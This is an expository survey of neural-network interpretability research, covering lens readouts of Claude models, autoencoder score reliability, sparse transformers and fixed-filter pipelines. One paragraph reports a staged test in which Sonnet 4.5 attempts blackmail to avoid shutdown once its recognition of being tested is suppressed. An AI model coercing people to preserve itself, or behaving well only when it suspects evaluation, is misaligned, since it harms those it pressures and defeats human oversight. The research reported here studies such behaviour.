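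$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{final,\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own last step, which turns final activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of tokens. $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix what an activation generally means with how the model uses it in that prompt.

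One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens output at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the concept swap simply replaced the answer because the "spider" direction contains a bit of "8" and the "ant" direction a bit of "6". Over 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements chosen at random from the same category,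 the concept swap put the expected new answer first in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

In an arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" correctly, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Kuo's group wants a pipeline to produce intermediate results that a person can read in the order the model computes them, and this network comes close to that without having been designed to.

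### How much of the network this reaches

The words that the lens picks out account for a small part of the model's activations but affect its answers disproportionately. Around 25 of the lens's directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for an unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can express and the remainder. The first part carried only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions for that concept at their original values.

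Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this small set of directions a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. It introduces the idea by contrasting adjusting one's posture, which happens unnoticed, with planning a shopping trip, which a person can describe and control.

Other computations bypass the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it. A readable intermediate value can have no effect on the output, so observing one is not enough to explain the output, whether in a language model or a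 one-pass pipeline.

When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across many layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text. So the lens partly explains how the model handles unstated intermediate steps, but reveals very little about how it parses a sentence or recalls a simple fact. The researchers can't interpret some readouts, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, and nobody yet knows what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

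Even a partial account can reveal what the output doesn't. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant that learns of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, a behavior that a tester who looked only at the original outputs would have missed.

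### Scoring the descriptions

In Gurnee and colleagues' method, each direction corresponds to a token, which serves as its label. A sparse autoencoder's features have no labels, and there may be tens of thousands of them, too many for people to read through, so researchers automate the labeling. They give one language model passages that activate a feature, and it writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score.

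van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether four such scores are stable enough to compare results between papers. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, token by token. For detection, the second model sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Fuzzing marks individual tokens and asks the model whether the marks fit the description. Purity checks whether the strongest activations belong only to the described concept.

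They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the descriptions, or the wording of a description. To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation,

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the conditions change. Near 0, the score on one run says almost nothing about the next, and estimates can even come out slightly negative. They treat anything under 0.5 as poor. The results for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, were as follows.

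| Score | New texts | New random draw | New describing model | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Purity | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on this model, though it should not affect them. The type of autoencoder, which papers usually want to compare, accounted for less than 7%. Average scores hide the problem because they barely change between draws. But for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less, so these scores are an unreliable way to choose individual features to study.

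Low reliability across texts is weaker evidence against the scores, since a feature may be about computer code and look vague on Wikipedia. However, the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation doesn't apply. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single scoring model, one layer per language model and at most 267 features per condition, and they don't claim that the result holds everywhere. They also tested only whether the scores are consistent, and a consistent score might still not measure understanding. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, these are functionally grounded tests, in which a language model replaces the person.

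Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing scores do not always distinguish a trained model from one that has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. On the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to about chance.

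So a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the network learned. The score probably comes from the text itself, in which most concepts appear rarely, and random weights may preserve that structure or even sharpen it. Heap and colleagues note that the gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and that earlier studies had found clear gaps in one-layer networks and in networks trained on chess. The features also differed. In random networks they tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The descriptions of the trained networks' features may well be accurate, but the usual scores can't show this without a random network for comparison.

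### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder is also a network trained end to end, so Kuo and Madni's complaint about random starting weights applies to the tool even if it doesn't matter for the network under study. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the effect of those weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

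Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features, and larger ones trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions. For example, one seed produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match under the other seed responded to odd characters inside longer words. Overlap was higher with longer training and with the older kind of autoencoder that uses a penalty term, and lower with larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but should not be taken for a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

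Two replies from 2026 suggest the finding is less serious than it looked, though neither refutes it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and counted how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model and a looser matching rule. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Switching off unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

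Individually the unstable features were not reproducible, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space in every run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* argues that much of the instability arises because the same region can be described with different sets of axes, just as one person might describe positions on a field by distances north and east and another by distances north-east and north-west. This result is reassuring for someone who wants to know where in the network something happens, but less so for someone who wants to name the parts, because the names would refer to axes that can change between runs.

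*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of causal localisation stayed stable when the physics networks were retrained from other seeds.

A stable dictionary would not be enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two autoencoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct the activations equally well, and still activate different features on the same input. In the two-neuron example, even with the directions for French, law and recipes fixed, an autoencoder that may use two features at a time can interpret $(0.6, 0.8)$ as either a recipe or a French legal text.

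Their remedy borrows a condition from signal processing. For a dictionary $D$ and any code $\mathbf{z}$ built from features that two observed inputs activate between them, the rebuilt activation must be nearly as long as the code:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le \lVert D\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2$$

The example badly violates the condition if recipes and French legal texts both occur. French at 0.6 plus law at 0.8 minus recipe at 1 adds up to zero, although the squared length of that code is 2. Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes are nearly unique when the condition holds and features occur in varied enough combinations. They also report that their modified TopK autoencoder is more stable and has lower reconstruction error than the standard version.

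A Saab filter bank passes this test perfectly, with $\delta = 0$, because its filters have length one and are at right angles to each other. Once the filters are fixed, each patch has only one set of responses. But a 5-by-5 patch allows at most 25 such filters, so if the patches contain more than 25 patterns worth naming, the filters can't give each pattern a separate response.

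## The case for building readable structure into end-to-end networks

Saab filters are orthogonal because their designers required it, and designers can also impose constraints on a network trained by backpropagation. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must predict concepts that people have named and base its output only on those predictions. Some researchers think a model's readability comes much more from such constraints than from the method of finding its weights. If they are right, Kuo's group is mistaken in crediting the readability of its models to training without backpropagation.

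### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of fitting a second model to imitate a black box and calling the imitation an explanation. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box, so an explanation that can't replace the black box must be wrong in some cases. An imitation can also match the predictions for the wrong reasons. Suppose a black box uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who relied on the imitation would wrongly conclude that the black box uses race.

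Rudin's objection is weaker against the best work on language models, because replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" inside a network tests the network itself. But a sparse autoencoder only approximately reconstructs a layer's activations, so an explanation based on that reconstruction can still be wrong in the way Rudin describes.

Rudin prefers models whose form is constrained so that they are useful to someone, or so that they respect what people know about the subject. A model might use very few terms, or never lower its estimate of risk when a risk factor rises. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program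 called CORELS finds the list by minimising

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a fourth rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place.

CORELS doesn't use backpropagation, but it evaluates the whole rule list by the error of its final predictions. In that respect it is closer to end-to-end training than to a one-pass pipeline. The list is readable because the penalty $\lambda$ keeps it short. Saab filters are also constrained, but not in how many pixels they use, so a first-stage filter can draw on all 25 pixels of its patch. Rudin's argument therefore supports Kuo's group in preferring to design interpretable models rather than explain opaque ones afterward, but it gives no particular reason to avoid backpropagation.

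Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model.

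Her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. She acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Nobody has a short list of rules that can replace a language model either, so for vision and language tasks the constraint has to be built into the network.

### Networks in which most weights are zero

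Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. They used backpropagation as usual, but after each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a person to follow.

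They measured readability by the size of circuits. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, a pruning program froze as many nodes (neurons and similar parts) as it could at their average values while keeping the error on the task low. The circuit's size was the number of connections among the remaining nodes. At the same task error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or "dense", model that predicted code equally well.

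The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening quote, and another responds positively to double quotes and negatively to single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

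A second circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another, which affects how many brackets should close it. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed. This is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit is, because the explanation led the researchers to a mistake they had no other reason to expect.

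The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. For harder tasks, concepts are still often spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and leave most of their capacity unused when the numbers are scattered. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team describes having to train an interpretable model from scratch as a downside they tolerate to get clean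 circuits.

The team also hopes to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. Changing the "quote type" value in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model's activations made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Using sparse models this way would mean explaining a dense network after it was trained, which Rudin wanted to avoid.

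### Checking the circuits

A small circuit is only useful if the full model works the same way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, mostly replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned it. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

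Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the original model. In another test, each prompt named two people, and the circuit had to choose a pronoun for the first. All the training prompts paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also get the right answer by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits apparently relied on this shortcut. They failed when both people had the same sex, while the full model got 81% of those prompts right.

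The post blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. The post also replaced frozen values with zeros instead of averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. A commenter suggests that a program that can delete many nodes at once may pick deletions whose effects cancel out, and recommends deleting random or deliberately awkward subsets instead. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because the failure predicted from it also occurred in the unpruned model.

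In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a weight to zero, find where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short rules describing those places. A rule might be "the word after an opening quotation mark". To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

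Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 2 of those units, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 9 units, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so it is 80%. The weight passes the 75% threshold. A rule that applies to more than half of the text doesn't count.

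The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two short-story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that the sparsity constraint makes individual weights easier to describe. The paper's abstract gives a more favorable range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models fail the strictest test, and even when a weight passes, the rule for when it matters may not explain what it does. It isn't clear that sparsity helps image models as much, since their smaller circuits have not reliably had more readable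 parts.

### Units built as logical operations

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, constrains what a unit can compute and leaves the number of connections alone. The design extends the logical feed-forward units of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* to attention. A unit first computes two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and squeezes each into the range from 0 ("absent") to 1 ("present"). It then combines them in one of two ways:

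$$A \text{ and } B = A \times B, \qquad A \text{ and not } B = A \times (1 - B)$$

If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.2, the results are 0.18 and 0.72. Some feed-forward units also scan the earlier text for a feature. Training determines what $A$ and $B$ detect, and adds a penalty proportional to $v(1-v)$ for each input value $v$. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes inputs towards a clear yes or no.

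Oskin counts a value as selective if it varies with the text and is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time. In the combined models, 30–35% of the attention values were selective and 64–69% were practically constant. Hardly any were selective in the early layers, but 87–88% were in the eighth and ninth. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward layers do the work in the early layers instead, and describes the early attention as still opaque.

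The feed-forward layers are the more readable half, with units for comparatives ("less", "faster"), negation and conditional words such as "if". But depending on the version, only a quarter or half of their units are logical operations, and the rest are ordinary neurons. Knowing that a unit computes "$A$ and not $B$" also doesn't reveal what the inputs $A$ and $B$ stand for. At best 25% of these inputs were selective, and almost none were without the penalty.

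The model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Two of the largest contributions come from a unit that promotes superlatives and another that promotes negative words. An ordinary network of the same size also chose "worst", and Oskin found similar units in it after training. In both networks the labels come from looking at which words a unit promotes, so the new design still requires analysis after training, but it also reveals the operation inside each unit. The superlative unit computes "one kind of determiner and not another", determiners being words like "the" and "my". Oskin doesn't claim to understand why this produces superlatives. The unit is still unexplained even though its formula is completely explicit, and most Saab responses have the same problem.

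The logical units may reduce performance very little. After one pass through the training text, two readable versions predicted the last word of 24.7% and 26.1% of passages in a standard test, against 25.4% for the ordinary network. After a second pass, they scored 26.4% and 26.2% against 27.5%, and the ordinary network also did better on a grammar test. Oskin calls this parity, which is reasonable given that each model had only one training run, but the results are also consistent with a small loss that grows with training. The models have 125 million parameters, and nobody knows yet whether the result holds for larger ones.

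### Where training works around the constraint

Training can satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. In an early design, Oskin required each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) to express its output directly as words from the vocabulary, so that anyone could read it. Training reduced the error by making the heads promote the same common words regardless of the text, so their outputs were readable but the heads detected nothing.

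A penalty on large values can fail for a similar reason. If the values have no fixed range, training can halve them all and double the weights that use them, which halves the penalty without changing the network's behaviour. Squeezing the values between 0 and 1 prevents this but can cause training to collapse. Training collapsed when nine of the twelve heads in each layer had squeezed values, but succeeded when six or all twelve did. Designers have to test which constraints a network can be trained under.

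End-to-end networks can include filters whose formulas are already known. In *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, Tarafdar (2026) places wavelet filters, which separate a signal into coarse and fine detail, inside networks trained by backpropagation. Some of the intermediate results are therefore defined before training starts, a property that Kuo and Madni claim for green learning. One of these models estimates air temperature at different heights from microwave measurements, with a typical error of 1.15 degrees and only 528 parameters. A person could look through that many parameters, but this doesn't show that a meteorologist would learn anything from them.

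A one-pass pipeline has the advantage that later steps can't change its filters, so the properties their designers proved hold on any training data, with no penalties to tune. But the filters can't adapt to the task. The neuron that separates single from double quotes formed in a sparse network because predicting the closing mark requires that distinction. A Saab filter would isolate the type of quote only if that were one of the main ways the input varied.

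## Whether fixed filter weights make a model easier to explain

Kuo and Madni see an advantage in filters that can't drift, although such filters also can't adapt to their task. They contrast a network's filter responses, which "keep evolving" during training and end up depending on the seed and the batches, with one-pass weights, which don't change "once computed". The implied argument is that an explanation of a Saab filter describes something definite, whereas a neuron is only one of many that training could have produced.

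Once training ends, an end-to-end network's weights are as fixed as a feedforward pipeline's. The two differ in why the weights have their values, and in whether an explanation of the model will still hold after the developers refit it.

### How firmly the data determine a filter

Computing Saab filters twice from the same patches gives the same filters, apart from possible changes of sign. (An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and which one you get depends on the software.) The computation has no random starting point, which is an advantage over backpropagation.

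A new set of patches is another matter. Suppose that patches vary mainly in two ways, in their left-right contrast with a variance of 2 and in their top-bottom contrast with a variance of 1.9. If the two contrasts are uncorrelated, the first AC filter measures left-right contrast and nothing else. Now suppose that a second set of images has the same variances, but a small covariance of 0.1 between the contrasts. The first filter turns by an angle $\theta$, where

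$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times \text{covariance}}{\text{difference of the variances}} = \frac{0.2}{0.1} = 2$$

This makes $\theta$ about 32 degrees. The new filter gives left-right contrast a weight of 0.85 and top-bottom contrast a weight of 0.53. For a patch with a left-right contrast of 1 and a top-bottom contrast of 3, the response rises from 1 to 2.4. The label "left-right contrast" would therefore no longer be accurate for this filter.

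With variances of 2 and 0.5, the same covariance turns the filter by only about 4 degrees, and the response goes from 1 to 1.2. So a filter is more stable when its variance is well separated from its neighbours'. When two variances are nearly equal, new data can even reverse their order, which swaps the first and second filters. In the channel-wise version of the pipeline, every path that began with "first filter" would then begin with a different pattern.

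The two filters together are much more stable than either one alone. The patch's responses were 1 and 3 before the turn and 2.4 and 2.0 after it, and the squares add up to about 10 in both cases. A pipeline that keeps both filters loses no information. But boosted trees set thresholds on individual responses, so the trees would need refitting, and any explanation that quoted a threshold would need revising.

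The evidence on how much the covariance varies between samples favours Kuo's side. Kuo and colleagues observed that the first layer's covariance matrix on CIFAR-10 settles with hundreds of the 50,000 training images. Each image supplies 784 patches, so 100 images supply 78,400. In the example above, a covariance of 0.1 is about the chance error expected from 380 independent patches. With 78,400 independent patches, the error would shrink to about 0.007, which would turn the filter by 4 degrees even though the variances are nearly equal. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they aren't independent and the real error is larger. Chen and Kuo later observed that PixelHop's filters settle within about 2,500 images, which also supports Kuo's side.

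Both observations concern samples from a single collection of pictures, so they don't cover the changes in data that worry people who maintain a model. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, and the new images may have different statistics. The second-stage filters depend on the first-stage responses, so refitting the first stage changes everything after it. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the old filters and refitting only the feature selection and the classifier. They can do much the same with a trained network by freezing its early layers and retraining the rest.

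### Same filters, different decisions

Fixed filters don't guarantee a fixed model, even when the data don't change. The evidence comes from an experiment that Kuo and colleagues ran for a different purpose in their 2018 paper. They built three one-pass versions of LeNet-5 that had identical convolutional filters and differed only in the clustering that creates the pseudo-labels for the later layers. The first two versions divided each digit into twelve clusters, for a total of 120, but chose the starting centres by different rules. The third also had 120 clusters, but divided five of the digits into thirteen each and the other five into eleven each.

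They then used DeepFool, which looks for a very small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. They ran it against one version at a time and tested the other versions on the altered images. On unaltered images, the one-pass design correctly classifies 97.2% of MNIST and 62% of CIFAR-10.

| Network classifying the altered images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The one-pass version under attack | 2% | 15–17% |
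| The other two one-pass versions | 78–81% | 47–49% |
| The same architecture trained by backpropagation | 97% | 68% |

If the three versions classified images in the same way, they would all misclassify the same ones. The first two versions differ only in their starting centres, while the third also has a different number of clusters. The first two, too, get 78–79% of each other's altered digits right, so changing the starting centres alone produces a different classifier.

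It is harder to tell how different the versions are, because DeepFool pushes an image only just across the boundary between two digits, and a slight shift of the boundary is enough to put the image back on the correct side. The versions clearly have a lot in common, since the attacks lower the siblings' accuracy on MNIST by 16 to 19 points but lower that of the network trained by backpropagation, which gets 99.9% of unaltered digits right, by only about 3. Kuo and colleagues don't report how often the versions disagree about unaltered digits, which would be more useful for explaining a decision.

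They present the differences as an advantage, because several variants that need little compute can vote. Kuo and Madni concede in the overview that green learning needs other mechanisms to improve performance because its filters don't vary. They suggest combining features or decisions from several parts of the pipeline. The designers therefore welcome reproducible filters for transparency but look for variety elsewhere to improve performance.

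Later pipelines can omit the clustering. The feature test and the least-squares normal transform always give the same result on the same data. But Kuo and Madni also recommend the subspace learning machine, a decision tree that splits on weighted sums of features, and its published versions find the weights by a probabilistic search or a particle-swarm method. Recording the seed makes these searches repeatable, but it can do the same for a backpropagation run, so a pipeline with a random search in its last stage differs less from an end-to-end trained network in this respect.

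### What two training runs have in common

Kuo and Madni's description of end-to-end training suggests that two networks trained from different random seeds have little in common internally. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether this happens in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached similar accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Li and colleagues then compared pairs of networks, measuring how closely each unit's responses to the validation images correlated with those of every unit in the same layer of the other network. They used these correlations to look for each unit's best match.

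In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1, so both networks had learned practically the same filter. The worst-matched had correlations of about 0.3, so they had no real counterpart in the other network. Matches were closest on average in the first and fifth convolutional layers and poorest in the fourth. The Saab filter that turned by 32 degrees would have a correlation of about 0.86 with its former self, though this comparison slightly favors the networks because Li and colleagues changed the seed and kept the data. Some learned filters are therefore reproduced more closely under a new seed than a badly separated Saab filter is on new data, while others aren't reproduced at all.

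Li and colleagues suspected that some filters matched poorly because networks can use different numbers of filters for the same variation. For example, one network might use six filters for human faces where another uses five, leaving one filter without a match even though both networks represent faces equally well. They found that groups of units in different networks spanned the same low-dimensional spaces but used different axes. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds show the same pattern, as do the two Saab filters with nearly equal variances.

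Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, took this further by asking whether a rotation could turn one network's activations into another's, without matching individual units. Suppose a two-neuron layer in one network responds to two pictures with $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, and the same layer in a second network responds with $(5, 0)$ and $(4.8, -1.4)$. No neuron in the first network behaves like a neuron in the second. But the second network's responses are the first's rotated, so lengths and angles are unchanged, and multiplying the two responses entry by entry and adding the results gives 24 in both networks. The next layer can undo the rotation with its own weights, so both networks can compute the same thing.

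Guth and colleagues trained networks of very different widths (the number of channels per layer) and measured how far apart their activations remained after rotating them to match as closely as possible. They tested two architectures. In scattering networks, the spatial filters are fixed wavelets and training determines only how to combine channels. The other architecture was ResNet-18, a standard network for photographs. In the scattering networks, trained on CIFAR-10, the distance shrank in every layer as width increased. In the ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, it shrank in most layers, but in the last few the remaining distance was about as large as the activations.

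They also compared the weights, using the covariance

$$C \approx \frac{1}{d}\,W^{\top}W$$

where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $d$ its number of neurons. This matrix records which combinations of inputs the layer as a whole weights heavily, regardless of which neuron does it. After alignment, networks from different seeds had the same leading directions in $C$, and the matrices converged as the networks grew wider. In one layer with a width of 128, about 30 directions were enough to preserve the accuracy. For reasons of computing cost, they tested convergence of the weights only on small scattering networks with three hidden layers.

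In the most striking test, Guth and colleagues measured the weight covariances in a trained network with seven hidden layers, then replaced the weights with random ones that had the same covariances, rotated to fit the layer before. They call the result a rainbow network. At the largest width, it classified 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, or 89% after they retrained the final classifier, compared with 92% for the original network. This supports Kuo and Madni's claim, at least for this kind of network, that the exact values of individual units don't matter much. The covariances still give us something definite to explain, because they hardly depend on the random seed.

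On ImageNet, random weights with the right covariances could not adequately replace learned weights at the widths people use. Guth and colleagues connect this with evidence that neurons in such networks sometimes specialise in something recognisable. The fixed wavelets also matter to the result, because ordinary learned spatial filters pick out particular orientations, which a single Gaussian distribution can't reproduce.

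One of their findings supports the idea behind green learning. They ran principal component analysis on the inputs to each layer, without using labels, and compared the leading components with the directions the trained weights used. The match was close to the best possible in the early layers and got worse with depth, where the labels had more influence. So in these networks, backpropagation gives the early layers directions fairly close to those a one-pass method would start with, which makes it hard to argue that the one-pass method's early weights are transparent while the backpropagated ones are arbitrary.

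### Accounting for the weights that training produces

The same seven-layer experiment suggests where the seed goes. Guth and colleagues followed the weights through training and found that they could write them approximately as

$$W(t) \approx G\,C(t)^{1/2}$$

where $G$ is the random matrix from which training started and $C(t)$ is the covariance at time $t$. Training stretched the starting weights along a few directions, beginning with the most important, and otherwise left them nearly where they were. One could practically recover the starting weights from the finished ones. The randomness of the batches, which Kuo and Madni list among the accidents of training, had a negligible effect on the neurons' relative positions. Nobody should assume that this holds for other architectures, but here the accidental part of the weights and the learned part come apart cleanly.

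That still leaves the learned part to explain. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for it. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of one layer. For training example $p$, the gradient $g_p$ lists how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change in each of that layer's inputs. The claim is that after training

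$$W^{\top}W \propto \frac{g_1 g_1^{\top} + g_2 g_2^{\top} + \dots + g_n g_n^{\top}}{n}$$

If a layer has two inputs and the gradient is $(3, 0)$ for half of the examples and $(0, 1)$ for the other half, the average on the right side of the formula is a diagonal matrix with entries 4.5 and 0.5. The formula then predicts that the squared weights on the first input add up to nine times those on the second. In words, a layer gives more weight to inputs that the output depends on more.

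Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, using networks with five hidden layers, and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides of the formula. For four questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. They proved the formula only for networks that learn one layer at a time under special conditions. A later paper, *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), changes the formula by raising the matrix on the right to a power between 0 and 1. It uses one half, which would make the ratio in the example three to one instead of nine to one.

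Unlike the definition of a Saab filter, the formula doesn't let one calculate the weights in advance, because its right-hand side depends on the gradients of the trained network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do use it to learn features without backpropagation, but they have to start from a crude predictor and repeatedly compute the matrix, reweight the inputs and refit. The formula does give a reason for the weights, though, and the reason can be informative. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, and it was right about 91% of the time. Both sides of the formula showed that the first layer mainly used the eyes. Replacing everybody's lips with those of one person lowered the accuracy by 3.66%, while doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.22%.

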